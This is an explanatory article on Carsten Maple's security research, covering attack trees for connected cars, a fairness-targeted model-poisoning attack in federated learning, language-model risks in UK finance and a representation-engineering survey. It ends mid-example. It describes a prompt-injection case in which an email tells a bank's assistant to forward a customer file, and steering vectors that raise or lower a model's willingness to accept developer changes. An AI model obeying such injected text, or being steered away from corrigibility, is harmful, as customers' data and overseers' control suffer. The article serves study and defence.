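# Carsten Maple on AI security and representation engineering for language models

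## Who is Carsten Maple, and how does he study the security of AI systems?

Carsten Maple is Professor of Cyber Systems Engineering at the University of Warwick and a Fellow of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence. Much of his research concerns the security of connected machines such as cars, power grids and household devices. Many of those machines now run on AI, and his research has moved toward AI as well. He has written about attacks on machine learning and the risks of language models in finance. He is the last of nine authors on a February 2025 survey of representation engineering, a family of methods for finding and changing the internal states that encode concepts such as honesty in a language model.

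A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Language models can write, answer questions and act as agents, and chatbots are built on them. AI security means protecting AI systems from people who try to corrupt, mislead, steal or misuse them. For example, a bank might stop customers from persuading its chatbot to reveal someone else's balance.

### Posts and interests

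Maple has been at Warwick since at least 2019. He holds a chair in WMG, formerly Warwick Manufacturing Group. He moved there from the University of Bedfordshire, where he was Professor of Applicable Computing and Pro Vice Chancellor for research and enterprise.

He also leads Warwick's Academic Centre of Excellence in Cyber Security Research. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a UK government agency, and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder, award the centre this title. He already held the role in 2019, according to Tessolve's conference notice *Establishing Trustworthy CAV Systems*, when the centre's name still included GCHQ, the NCSC's parent agency. The University of Warwick's *Cyber Security* page lists him as the centre's Principal Investigator. The university's secure systems group has more than 25 researchers and practitioners, and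 a laboratory there tests the hardware and software inside internet-connected products.

Maple was a Turing Fellow by July 2021, according to the Tommy Flowers Network's announcement of one of his talks, *The Role of Trust in Unlocking the Potential of Industry 4.0* (2021). At the Alan Turing Institute, he is a principal investigator on a $9 million project on trustworthy digital identity.

PETRAS is a national research centre for the security of the Internet of Things, or everyday objects connected to a network. When it was still a research hub, Maple was its technical lead for privacy and trust and for projects on transport, control systems and supply chains, according to FOSI's *Carsten Maple*. By 2021 he was a co-investigator in charge of transport and mobility. It is unclear whether he still holds that role. GASA, an alliance against scams, listed it in a biography for the 2025–2026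 academic year, but a Singapore FinTech Festival biography from the same period did not.

Both organisations name him as research innovation director of the National Edge AI Hub. Edge AI runs where the data are produced, such as in a car or camera, rather than on a distant server. Newcastle University (2024) announced that the hub is one of nine sharing £80 million from the EPSRC. The University of Hull lists the hub's grant as £9.6 million and its dates as February 2024 to January 2029. Hull does not include Warwick among the member universities, but Ojha (2025) does in *Safeguarding AI*, a set of slides from the hub.

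Maple has a commercial interest too. Plenitude Consulting's *Carsten Maple* page lists him as Senior Technical Advisor to its AI Assurance team, and FinTech Global reports that he advises numerous banking organisations on security, privacy and the use of AI. Neither page is dated. This interest matters most for what he says about AI in finance, since a firm that offers AI assurance gains when its clients take AI risk seriously.

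GASA credits Maple with more than 450 peer-reviewed papers. Nearly all the papers listed in *Carsten Maple*, his entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, have co-authors. With so many shared papers, it is hard to tell from his name alone how much he contributed to any one of them.

### Attack surfaces, adversarial examples and poisoned data

An attack surface is all the points where an attacker can put data into a system or take data out of it. A modern car's attack surface includes its radio antennas, its USB port and the wireless sensors in its tyres.

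An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. The standard illustration is a 3D-printed turtle that an object detector misclassified as a gun. *AdvScan* (2026), a study of how to detect such inputs, uses the usual formal definition. Let $F$ be a model that maps an input $x$ to a label. The attacker chooses a perturbation $\delta$ so that the altered input $x' = x + \delta$ gets a different label, meaning $F(x') \neq F(x)$. The attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

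Data poisoning happens before the model is in use. The attacker corrupts the training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. For example, an attacker could add thousands of fake defaults by customers from one district to a bank's loan records. A model trained on those records may then reject applicants from that district.

### Reading the attack surface of a driverless car

Maple's work on vehicles shows his approach to a system most clearly. In *A Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Reference Architecture for Attack Surface Analysis*, Maple, Bradbury and colleagues (2019) looked for a workable way to list the routes an attacker could take into a self-driving car that exchanges data with its surroundings. Maple conceived and supervised the study and raised the money for it. His co-authors Matthew Bradbury, Anh Tuan Le and Kevin Ghirardello developed the method and wrote the first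 draft.

A reference architecture is a general plan for a type of system, which an engineer fills in with the parts of a particular one. Several already existed for vehicles. The authors thought some required so much detail that a manufacturer would struggle to use them for security, while others had too little to reveal certain attacks. Their own plan includes what each component does and how the components communicate, because an attacker has to know both. It leaves out business relations and represents the operating system and the hardware as "virtual" components that interact with all the others.

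The plan has four parts: the vehicle, the devices people bring into it (phones, keys, dashcams), the "edge" (roadside units, traffic lights, smart car parks) and the cloud. It divides the vehicle into separate components for wireless communication, physical ports, sensors, storage, data analysis, energy, actuation, logging, entertainment and the driver's controls, and lists known attacks on each. The connections between components matter as much as the components themselves. For example, the brake pedal is not connected directly to the brakes, because an anti-lock system analyses the driver's request first and may change it.

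To get from the plan to an attack surface, the analyst replaces the abstract boxes with real parts and then builds attack trees, diagrams with the attacker's goal at one end and the possible ways of reaching it branching off. Maple and colleagues give the procedure in five steps:

1. State the attacker's goal.
2. Find the component that the attacker must finally control to reach it.
3. List the points where the attacker could enter from outside.
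4. Trace the paths along the links from each entry point to that component.
5. Remove the paths that this attacker lacks the skill, equipment or physical presence to follow.

They applied this to a car that parks itself in an automated garage, a case that Dominic and colleagues had analysed in 2016. The new plan reproduced five of the earlier threats, including a thief who replays the signal that summons the car. It also revealed new ones, such as an attacker hiding a device in the garage that imitates the roadside equipment with a stronger signal. Cars would connect to the device, placing the attacker between car and cloud. The attacker could then read payment details or send too many cars to the same spaces until the garage jams.

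The other case is a real attack that researchers at the Chinese company Tencent carried out on a Tesla. The car connected by default to a known, unprotected WiFi hotspot and opened a web page on its entertainment screen. The researchers set up a hotspot with the same name and a stronger signal, so the car joined theirs and its web traffic went to their server. They then combined several flaws in the browser to make it run their own code. This did not yet give them much control over the car, but it also let them read stored data, including debugging information that described how to upgrade the firmware, the low-level software of the car's components. They used this information to install their own firmware, which could listen to, send and block messages on the CAN bus, the internal network that connects the components.

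Even then, a safety feature stopped them from opening the boot while the car was moving. They got round it by blocking certain messages, and could then open the boot in motion or disable the automatic door locks. The attack started with a WiFi signal and went through the browser, operating system, storage and firmware to the internal network, where it could control physical parts of the car.

Tesla isolated the browser from the rest of the system, separated the memory of the operating system's core from that of ordinary programs, and required code to have a valid signature. The fixes reached cars over the air within two weeks. Maple and colleagues drew the attack as a tree, added entry points other than the browser, and showed which branches the fixes blocked. They also pointed out that a channel that can update every car in two weeks could deliver malicious firmware too.

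The paper gives only weak evidence that the method finds attacks nobody has thought of. The Tesla path was already public when the authors drew it. In the garage example, some of the extra threats came from adding parts to the diagram. Including mains power, for instance, adds the threat of someone cutting it. The authors did all the analysis by hand, and nobody measured whether a different analyst with the same plan would produce the same list. I think the more modest case for the method is sound enough, since threats that run through several components are easy to miss when each component is reviewed separately.

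Maple's later work on vehicles uses the same sort of analysis. *Securing Cloud-Assisted Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sheik, Maple and colleagues, 2024) compares attack trees with other ways of analysing threats and describes attackers by motivation, capability and opportunity. Maple has also co-written studies of how an attacker could disturb a power grid by using internet-connected devices to change electricity demand.

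### Poisoning a model that many parties train

Maple's papers on machine learning often concern federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their data. A central server sends the current model to each participant, which trains it on its own records and returns only the changes. The server combines these changes and starts another round. Hospitals or banks can train a model together this way without handing over patient or customer files. Maple has worked with others on strengthening that privacy by adding statistical noise or encrypting what participants send. The same privacy makes the system harder to secure, because the server cannot inspect the data behind an update.

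*Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning* (Kasyap, Fang and colleagues, 2025), on which Maple is fourth of five authors, examines how a dishonest participant could make a model treat two groups of people more unequally while keeping it about as accurate as before. Ruining the model would be noticed. The attacker corrupts the update it sends and leaves its records alone, so this is model poisoning rather than data poisoning. Kasyap and colleagues chose this method because tampering with data tends to make predictions worse and so is easier to detect.

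Their main measure of unfairness is the demographic parity gap. If the model gives a favourable decision to a share $p_0$ of one group of people and a share $p_1$ of the other, the gap is

$$M = |p_0 - p_1|.$$

A lender's model that approves 60% of men and 30% of women has a gap of 0.30. An honest participant adjusts the model's weights $w$ to minimise its prediction error $l(w)$. The attacker minimises

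$$l(w) - \lambda M$$

instead, so that a larger gap counts as a success. The number $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the attacker will give up for unfairness. Training normally needs to know how $M$ responds to small changes in the weights, and $M$ often has no usable derivative. The attacker therefore nudges the weights slightly up and down, measures the gap each time and estimates the slope from the difference.

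Kasyap and colleagues tried this on five standard datasets. Each run had ten participants, one or two of them malicious, and 50 rounds of training, and they averaged the results over ten runs. They tested seven rules for combining updates on the server. FedAvg takes a weighted average. Krum, which keeps a single update, and Trimmed Mean are both built to resist corrupted updates. FairFed gives less weight to participants who make the model less fair, and FairTrade builds fairness into local training. The table shows the results for five of the rules on Adult, a dataset in which one person in four belongs to the positive class.

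| Server's rule | No attacker: accuracy / gap | One attacker: accuracy / gap | Two attackers: accuracy / gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.708 / 0.371 | 0.724 / 0.443 | 0.713 / 0.498 |
| Krum | 0.670 / 0.267 | 0.726 / 0.383 | 0.717 / 0.389 |
| Trimmed Mean | 0.717 / 0.375 | 0.719 / 0.414 | 0.717 / 0.432 |
| FairFed | 0.708 / 0.368 | 0.723 / 0.442 | 0.714 / 0.498 |
| FairTrade | 0.708 / 0.020 | 0.700 / 0.049 | 0.697 / 0.084 |

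One attacker among ten participants widens the gap under every rule but barely changes accuracy. FairFed does no better than plain averaging. It looks for participants whose fairness differs because their data differ, but here the data were distributed at random, so it gave every participant nearly the same score. FairTrade resists the attack best by far. Its gap with two attackers is still less than a quarter of the gap under plain averaging with none.

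The paper's headline figure, an increase in bias of "up to 90%", comes from FairTrade on the KDD dataset, where one attacker raised the gap from 0.001 to 0.010 (one percentage point). The 90% is the rise divided by the final value; dividing by the starting value, which is more usual, would give 900%. Under plain averaging on the Adult dataset, the gap rose from 0.371 to 0.443. That is an increase of only 16% by the paper's method, but it matters far more to the people affected.

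The attack is also easier to detect when the data is divided by personal attributes, so that each participant sees a different population, as banks in different regions would. In this setting, two attackers raised the gap under FedAvg from 0.314 to 0.986, which means almost everyone in one group got the favourable decision and almost no one in the other did. But accuracy fell from 0.723 to 0.503, and a server operator who checked accuracy would notice. The researchers acknowledge the drop and attribute it to the uneven data. The claim that the attack is hard to detect therefore rests mainly on the random split, which is the less realistic of the two.

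There are other reasons for caution. The networks were tiny, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. An accuracy of 0.71 on the Adult dataset is easy to maintain, since a model that predicted "no" for everybody would score 0.75 (if the column reports plain rather than balanced accuracy). On the Law dataset, two attackers failed against Krum, which finished with a slightly smaller gap than it had without them. The paper mentions runs with 50 participants but gives no figures for them. Still, small networks are enough to show that a defence built to catch damage to accuracy can miss another kind of damage, and the experiments do show this.

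### What carries over from cars to models

The 2019 map already included machine learning in the vehicle's data analysis component, which Maple and colleagues rank with communication and sensors as the parts to protect first. An altered object in the road, seen through a camera, misleads the software that identifies objects and may cause the vehicle to steer wrongly. This attack follows the same kind of path as the one through the Tesla's browser, and the same tree can include both. The map shows the component's inputs and outputs but not how the model inside works, so it does not explain why the software mistakes a turtle for a gun.

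The vehicle paper's advice about trust applies fairly well to federated learning. The paper recommends against relying heavily on any single component and suggests that components check one another, but warns that an attacker who controls several of them may defeat the check. Federated learning has much the same problem. Rules such as Trimmed Mean compare participants with one another, and on the Adult dataset they limited the harm but didn't prevent it. Adding a second attacker increased the harm.

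The kind of repairs available to Tesla don't carry over well to the attack Kasyap and colleagues studied. The Tencent team needed browser bugs and unsigned firmware, and Tesla could fix both. The malicious participant in Kasyap and colleagues' experiments doesn't have to break into anything. It is a legitimate member that sends a correctly formatted update through the usual channel, so a check on who sent it would find nothing wrong. Kasyap and colleagues test existing defences against the attack but don't propose any of their own.

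*Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, by Radanliev, Santos and Maple, deals with language models that act, whereas the other two papers don't deal with language models at all. Researchers commonly define robustness in terms of small changes to the inputs of a fixed model. The paper extends the threat model to systems that act with some autonomy, govern themselves and make decisions in a closed loop, where the result of one decision feeds into the next. Maple had faced a simpler version of this problem in his work on cars. A car's surroundings change as it moves, so a single risk assessment goes out of date. In 2019 he and his co-authors left the question of when to reassess to future work.

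## What risks does he see in language models, in finance, cyber defence and public policy?

Maple has written at length about language models in finance. According to GASA, he is a co-investigator on the £13 million Framework for Responsible AI in Finance (FAIR) project. FAIR is an EPSRC-funded partnership at the Alan Turing Institute. Two of Maple's three reports on AI in finance came out of FAIR. All three have co-authors, so none gives his views alone. His own statement as lead author of the 2024 report, quoted in The Digital Insider's *Large language models could ‘revolutionsise the finance sector within two years’*, was short and fairly upbeat. He said that banks had always adopted new technology quickly and that the work had produced "a common understanding of the use cases, risks, value and timeline".

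### Who wrote the reports, and on what evidence

*The AI Revolution* (Maple, Szpruch and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the literature on AI in finance without collecting new data. It covers many kinds of AI, and language models are a small part of it. Maple is the first of ten authors. Three of the others came from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms behave, and the paper's grant supported a trial scheme that sent FCA staff to work with the Turing.

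*The Impact of Large Language Models in Finance* (Maple, Sabuncuoglu and colleagues, 2024) covers only language models. Maple and Alpay Sabuncuoglu were the corresponding authors, and the 21 contributors included staff of HSBC, Lloyds, Standard Chartered, Accenture, the FCA and the Bank of England. Researchers from the Turing and HSBC surveyed the literature in the last quarter of 2023, then sent their findings to people from banks, insurers, regulators, consultancies and the law, 43 of whom came to a workshop. The participants answered questions through a polling app while note-takers recorded the discussion.

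*Leveraging Large Language Models in Finance* (Bagattini, Brière and colleagues, 2025) reports on a similar workshop with 38 experts in June 2024. The Turing ran it with the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU regulator, and the Institut Louis Bachelier, a French research institute. Maple is the fourth of five authors.

This evidence shows which risks researchers have raised and which ones worry people in the industry. Nobody in the three projects measured how often anything goes wrong.

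### Wrong answers, leaked data and shared mistakes

Language models sometimes hallucinate, producing false statements that sound plausible. In 2024 Maple and colleagues counted hallucination among the most significant obstacles to wide use of the models in finance, particularly in customer service. The workshop participants worried about it less than about privacy, because they expected a person to check the output before anyone acted on it. But they also saw that people who rely heavily on a model may stop questioning it (automation bias), so the check could get weaker as use grows. Maple and colleagues expected firms to put "fire breaks" between a model's output and its use in the business, so that somebody has to review it first.

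Bagattini and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to eliminate hallucinations from a model. They advise firms to plan for some rate of error and to catch bad outputs before they spread. The acceptable rate depends on the task. A chatbot that misinforms a customer damages the firm's reputation, while a faulty summary of a company's accounts can lead an analyst to make a bad investment.

Privacy was one of the highest priorities at the first workshop, where nearly half the participants raised it. Bank staff may paste confidential text into an unvetted language model, and a model may memorise records during training and later reveal them to unauthorised users. Banks also use language models to write up meetings and calls, and those notes can contain legally privileged information that is hard to track once it moves between departments. If a customer asks a bank to delete their personal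 data, the bank has to work out how to remove it from a trained model, and the participants had no answer to that. Bagattini and colleagues point out that if a bank bans the models, employees may use them on their own computers instead.

A model can also discriminate on a characteristic that is missing from its data. In their 2023 review, Maple and colleagues give the example of an insurer's model that has no data on gender but picks up a bias through the colour or brand of a customer's car. Such bias is harder to measure in language models, because the advice from a bank's chatbot often contains no yes-or-no decision from which to calculate a demographic parity gap, and the bank may not know which group the customer belongs to.

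Mistakes become more serious when many firms share them. If lenders all rely on similar models, a customer whom one lender wrongly rejects may be unable to borrow from any of them. In trading, firms train similar models on similar data, so the models give similar advice, and traders who follow it buy or sell at the same time. This herding can turn a fall in prices into a crash. The models are also more likely to fail in a crisis, because they learned from historical data that may contain no similar event. In 2023 Maple and colleagues relied on other researchers' warnings to argue that AI increases systemic risk, the danger that trouble spreads through the whole financial system, and admitted that there was only limited evidence for this.

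Participants in the 2024 workshop added two concerns specific to language models. Only a handful of companies can build and run the largest ones, so many banks depend on the same suppliers. When several models work together as agents, one model's output becomes another's input, which can create feedback loops that nobody notices. Radanliev, Santos and Maple worry about the same kind of loop in AI agents generally. Bagattini and colleagues limited their workshop to harms to firms and their clients, so it produced no further evidence on these market-wide risks.

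### Language models as targets and as defences

In 2024, Maple and colleagues relied on a list of ten weaknesses in language models from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a group that publishes guidance on software security. The first is prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that the model treats as an instruction. For example, an email to a bank might contain a sentence telling the bank's assistant to forward the customer's file. Other entries include poisoned training data, badly designed plug-ins, model theft, and "excessive agency", meaning that the model can do more without supervision than is safe. The accompanying diagram resembles Maple's 2019 map of the car. It shows each weakness at a point where data passes between users, the model, its plug-ins and outside sources.

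The workshop participants were especially concerned about suppliers. A bank can demand evidence that a vendor's system is secure, but a small firm has little influence over a multinational provider. Even a model that a bank installs to improve its security may run on a third party's infrastructure and bring new risks.

The authors regard closed models as more secure than open ones, whose weights anyone can download, because most models with an official digital signature are closed. But they also recommend exploring open models, because a bank can run one on its own machines and keep customer data in-house. These arguments concern different threats. A signature lets the bank confirm who released a model and that nobody has altered it since, while running the model locally keeps data away from the supplier. The argument for closed models is weaker, because developers can sign open models too,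 and a signature would still be valid if someone had poisoned the training data before the developer signed.

The advice on privacy involves a similar trade-off. All three reports mention federated learning as a way to protect customer data, but a bank that adopts it also takes on the risk of a dishonest participant, as in the experiments by Kasyap and colleagues.

Bagattini and colleagues found that cyber security was the participants' key concern, and several gave it as a reason for holding back on generative AI. They discussed mostly ordinary remedies, such as training staff, auditing model-written code and applying established software security principles. They also discussed limiting a model to a narrow set of activities to give attackers less to exploit, but some participants had found this difficult in practice.

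The case for language technology as a defence is weaker. In 2023 Maple and colleagues described software that reads all incoming email, recognises the patterns of phishing and deletes harmful messages before they affect the business. They didn't say how many attacks such a filter misses or how many legitimate emails it deletes, and a bank would need both figures to judge whether the filter is worth having. The 2024 publication suggested that language models could help find fraud in transaction records and insider trading in staff messages. The 2025 report also describes language models testing one another, with one simulating attacks to find another's weak points.

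None of the three security sections covers criminals' use of language models to write phishing emails or malicious code. They discuss the model only as something to protect or as a tool for defenders. This leaves out the attackers' side of the dual-use problem, including whether language models help a bank's attackers more than its security team.

### Testing a model with no fixed job

Participants in both workshops repeatedly discussed assurance, the work of producing evidence that a system is fit for its purpose. Banks already have checklists for the robustness of predictive models. A credit-scoring model has one task, so a bank can vary the inputs and count the errors. But a language model may both summarise contracts and draft customer letters, and what counts as a good answer differs between those tasks.

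The participants in 2024 proposed breaking the model's abilities into small tasks and testing each with the existing checklists. This would at least give banks something to measure, but a model that passes every test may still fail when the tasks are combined, much as the Tesla attack depended on a combination of flaws. The participants also asked for testing to continue after launch as part of running the system, which would help catch some of these failures.

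They cared less about a full account of how a model reaches its output. An explanation good enough for an auditor would be enough, along with a record of how each decision was made and a named owner responsible for the model. Bagattini and colleagues similarly argue that full explanations remain hard to obtain, and that a list of numerical weights would be of little use to a bank's customer anyway. Representation engineering is an attempt to get more than this from a model's internal states, but neither workshop report relies on it.

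In June 2024 the industry had no common baseline for accuracy. Firms compared the outputs of several models, made random checks, or used one model to check another. The last two are cheap, but models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. The 2025 paper calls for standard measures and financial benchmarks instead. Maple's role at Plenitude gives him an interest in this conclusion, but the participants' difficulties with testing are plausible even without his word.

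### How much the workshop figures can support

The two workshops asked about similar things only a few months apart, and the answers differ a good deal.

| Subject | Workshop for the 2024 report (43 participants) | Workshop of June 2024 (38 participants) |
|---|---|---|
| No use of language models | 35% used none in their own work | 16% said their organisation used none |
| Internal guidelines, out of 5 | 3.7 for robustness | 2.5 for being comprehensive and specific |
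| Public communication and customer service | Most said firms already used them, largely for internal training | 3 of 20 said their organisation already used them |
| Investment and financing | The only area where most did not report current use | 8 of 21 said their organisation already used them |

The fall from 3.7 to 2.5 does not necessarily show a loss of confidence, because different people were answering different questions. A guideline can be robust in what it covers and still leave out most of what staff do. The last two rows give a stronger reason for caution in comparing the workshops. Customer service was ahead of investment at the first workshop and behind it at the second, perhaps partly because the first group counted tools for training staff, which never reach a customer. Each question also had only about 20 answers, so one person moves the result by about five percentage points.

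The figures are more useful as a record of what people in the industry feared. At the first workshop, nearly everyone chose legal and reputational harm as the most likely and most damaging kind. At the second, that and poor quality of service ranked highest, while harm to human rights and well-being hardly featured. These answers are unsurprising from people who work for banks or supervise them. Neither workshop provides customers' ranking of the same harms, and someone who loses access to credit might well rank them differently.

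In 2024 Maple and colleagues concluded that the most advanced language models available early that year were not reliable enough for anything beyond low-risk internal work and should not automate important decisions. Most participants already expected language models to be used in investment banking and venture capital strategy within two years.

### Parliament and the regulators

GASA says Maple has given evidence to government committees on safety, security, privacy and identity, but does not name any inquiry. He is not on the witness list in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024).

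In their 2023 report, Maple and colleagues urged regulators to be proactive rather than reactive, to experiment with AI themselves and to reserve strict rules for high-risk uses. They preferred rules about outcomes to rules about a particular technology, because definitions of AI are broad and soon out of date. They thought regulators around the world had begun to replace "wait and see" with "test and learn". Their examples included the FCA's digital sandbox, where firms try out early ideas on synthetic data, and its regulatory sandbox for services nearly ready for the market.

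More than two years later, a committee of MPs disputed the progress. The Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) followed an inquiry that drew 84 written submissions and letters from six large AI and cloud providers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). More than 75% of UK financial firms were using AI, with insurers and international banks in the lead. Jones (2026) reported in *Financial services exposed to 'serious harm' from AI risks* that the MPs concluded the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury were taking a "wait-and-see" approach that exposed the public and the financial system to potentially serious harm.

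That 75% is close to the 72% that Maple and colleagues cited in 2023 from a Bank of England and FCA survey. That survey counted firms that were using or developing machine learning, so the similar figures do not show that adoption has stalled. Neither figure measures how much a firm depends on the technology. A bank that uses AI to summarise documents counts the same as one that uses it to approve loans.

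Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving firms more AI guidance* lists the committee's three main recommendations. The FCA should publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection and individual accountability rules apply to AI. The FCA and the Bank should run stress tests for market shocks caused by AI. The Treasury should designate major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties, which would bring them under the financial regulators' oversight.

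The last of these addresses the dependence on a few suppliers that worried participants at the 2024 workshop. The MPs wanted the stress tests to show what happens to the market when many firms' systems react to the same shock. In the stress tests Bagattini and colleagues describe, a firm checks that its own model still works when the data change or someone attacks it. A sandbox can't show the effect on the market either, because it tests one firm's product at a time.

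The FCA considered its existing rules flexible enough to cover AI. Its Consumer Duty already requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, whether or not they use AI. This fits the 2023 authors' preference for rules about outcomes, and it is a reasonable argument against writing new rules, but a weaker one against explaining the existing rules. In 2024 the workshop participants wanted clearer examples of what language models can and can't do, and in June that year others complained that their own firms' guidelines were too broad to help with actual tasks. A firm that is unsure how a general duty applies to a chatbot will struggle to write better guidelines.

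The committee published the replies on 16 April 2026. The Treasury agreed that safe adoption of AI offers significant opportunities for consumers and the economy, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). Breeden (2026), the Bank's Deputy Governor for Financial Stability, rejected the committee's phrase "wait and see" on the Bank's behalf in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. The Bank was already running scenario analyses and simulations and working with other countries' authorities on how AI agents might affect trading, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

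The tests will focus on herding. In 2023 Maple and colleagues were mainly concerned about human traders following similar advice from similar models. Agents that trade on their own would remove the human, and with them the chance that someone hesitates before selling. Simulations could supply some of the evidence that was missing in 2023, provided the simulated agents resemble the ones firms use.

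## How does representation engineering read and change what happens inside a language model?

Banks and regulators want benchmarks and stress tests, which evaluate a model by its output. Representation engineering works on the numbers the model computes while producing that output. It compares these numbers across contrasting inputs to find which ones correspond to a concept. Maple is the last author of the February 2025 survey of these methods (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025).

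### Who wrote the survey

Lukasz Bartoszcze, the survey's first author, is one of two authors who listed Wisent AI as their affiliation. Wisent publishes open-source software meant to stop harmful outputs and hallucinations by acting on a model's activations. A Wisent job advertisement, *Founding ML Engineer*, also mentions an editable chatbot for consumers and a diagnostics product for businesses. Bartoszcze introduced himself as the maker of Wisent's steering product on Product Hunt, a site where developers announce new products. He therefore has a commercial interest in the method, though the survey discusses its problems at length. The authors thank AI Safety Camp, a programme that organises research projects on AI safety, and the Feuer Scholarship at Warwick for their support.

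In computer science, the senior researcher who supervised the work is usually listed last among the authors. Maple is listed last, which suggests he had that role. As an author he shares responsibility for the text, but, as with his other co-written papers, the author list doesn't show which claims are his own.

The survey's main table sorts 40 methods by where in the model they act and by their goal: truthfulness, security, performance or personalisation. It also rates each method's performance, based on later criticism of the method, how much it harms the fluency of the model's text, and how broadly it was originally tested. These ratings are the authors' judgement, since nobody ran all 40 methods on the same task. Wehner and colleagues published a rival survey, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), in the same month as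 this one.

### Layers, activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the vector to compute a result and adds that result to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its numbers at a given layer are that layer's activations. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token at each layer.

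Training sets the model's weights, but the activations differ for every input. A developer can therefore change the activations during one conversation without changing the weights.

A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions in that space, so moving a point along the "honesty" direction makes honesty more or less present. The weak form of the hypothesis covers some concepts, and the strong form covers all of them.

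There is good evidence for the weak form. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges and colleagues removed a single direction, for positive or negative sentiment, while a model classified film reviews, and the model lost 76% of its accuracy above chance. Bartoszcze and colleagues also cite many concepts that simple linear methods can detect or steer, and some evidence that linear representations are easier to find in larger models. They warn that a change in output after an intervention doesn't prove that the direction is meaningful, because the change may come from unrelated geometry in the model's space. That explanation is less plausible for the sentiment result, since removing one arbitrary direction out of thousands would normally have little effect.

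The strong form is much more doubtful. Steering works for a wide range of concepts, which is some evidence for it, but the survey cites studies that found concepts that models probably don't represent linearly. Non-linear methods also read early layers better than linear ones do, and some features may appear only when others interact. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) found that a single direction did not fully capture truth, even within a small part of a layer. A second direction, at right angles to the best one, still separated true answers from false ones better than chance.

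The methods below need only the weak form, and only for the concept that the user wants to change.

### Reading a concept

The basic procedure comes from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, had already steered models with concept vectors a couple of months earlier, but Zou and colleagues treated reading and control together and applied them to many more concepts. They called their reading method linear artificial tomography, after brain scanning. It has three steps:

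1. Write prompts that make the concept vary. For honesty, the researcher gives the model the same task twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to lie. For a concept such as happiness, a template asks how much of it a passage contains.
2. Run the prompts through the model and record the activations at a chosen token. For concepts this is usually the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers.
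3. Subtract the activations in pairs and find the main direction along which the differences vary.

That direction is the reading vector $v$. To score a new text with activation $R$, the researcher takes the dot product $R \cdot v$, multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A higher score means more of the concept is present. Zou and colleagues typically needed just 5 to 128 example texts, and they used labels only to decide which end of the direction was positive and which layer worked best.

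They tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Across three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, the answer the model gave the highest probability was true 32% of the time on average. Choosing the answer with the highest truthfulness score raised this to between 57% and 61%, depending on the example texts. But asking the model to rate how true each answer was gave 47%, so about half of the improvement didn't require access to the activations.

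A linear probe reads activations in a similar way but learns from labelled examples. It is a small classifier that multiplies the activations $h$ by weights $W$, adds a constant $b$ and converts the result into probabilities:

$$p = \text{softmax}(Wh + b).$$

Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ until the probe predicts the labels as well as it can, while the language model stays fixed. Li and colleagues trained a separate probe on each attention head of LLaMA-7B. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens. Many of the probes did no better than guessing, but the best one correctly classified answers as true or false 83.3% of the time.

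A probe can find information that the model never uses. According to the survey, this risk grows with the probe's complexity, because a powerful classifier may compute the answer itself. Zou and colleagues therefore treat accurate reading as evidence of correlation only. To show that a pattern affects the model's behavior, they recommend stimulating or suppressing it and watching the output, removing it to see whether performance falls, and restoring it to see whether performance recovers.

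### Adding a steering vector

A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations while it runs, to push its output towards or away from a concept. The simplest way to build one from many examples is to average the differences between pairs. If $R_i^{+}$ is the activation on the positive prompt of pair $i$ and $R_i^{-}$ the activation on the negative one, then for $N$ pairs

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(R_i^{+} - R_i^{-}\right), \qquad R' = R + \alpha v.$$

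The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes away from the concept.

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built their vectors from multiple-choice questions. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. Subtracting the two activations cancels most of what they share. Averaging over hundreds of pairs then reduces the noise from any one question, including the difference between "A" and "B" if each letter marks the behaviour about equally often.

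They added the resulting vector at every token after the user's prompt. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of choosing a corrigible answer, such as agreeing to let developers change the model, from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The sycophancy vector had little effect, and adding it slightly lowered the sycophancy score, from 0.63 to 0.60.

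### A worked example

Suppose a layer had two numbers instead of 4,096. Two positive prompts give the activations (3, 1) and (5, 1), and their negative partners give (1, 1) and (1, 3). The differences are (2, 0) and (4, −2), so the steering vector is their average, $v = (3, -1)$.

The same vector can detect the concept in an activation. Its dot products are 8 and 14 with the positive activations, and 2 and 0 with the negative ones. A new activation $R = (1, 2)$ has a dot product of 1 with the vector, so it looks like a negative example.

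Steering with $\alpha = 0.5$ gives

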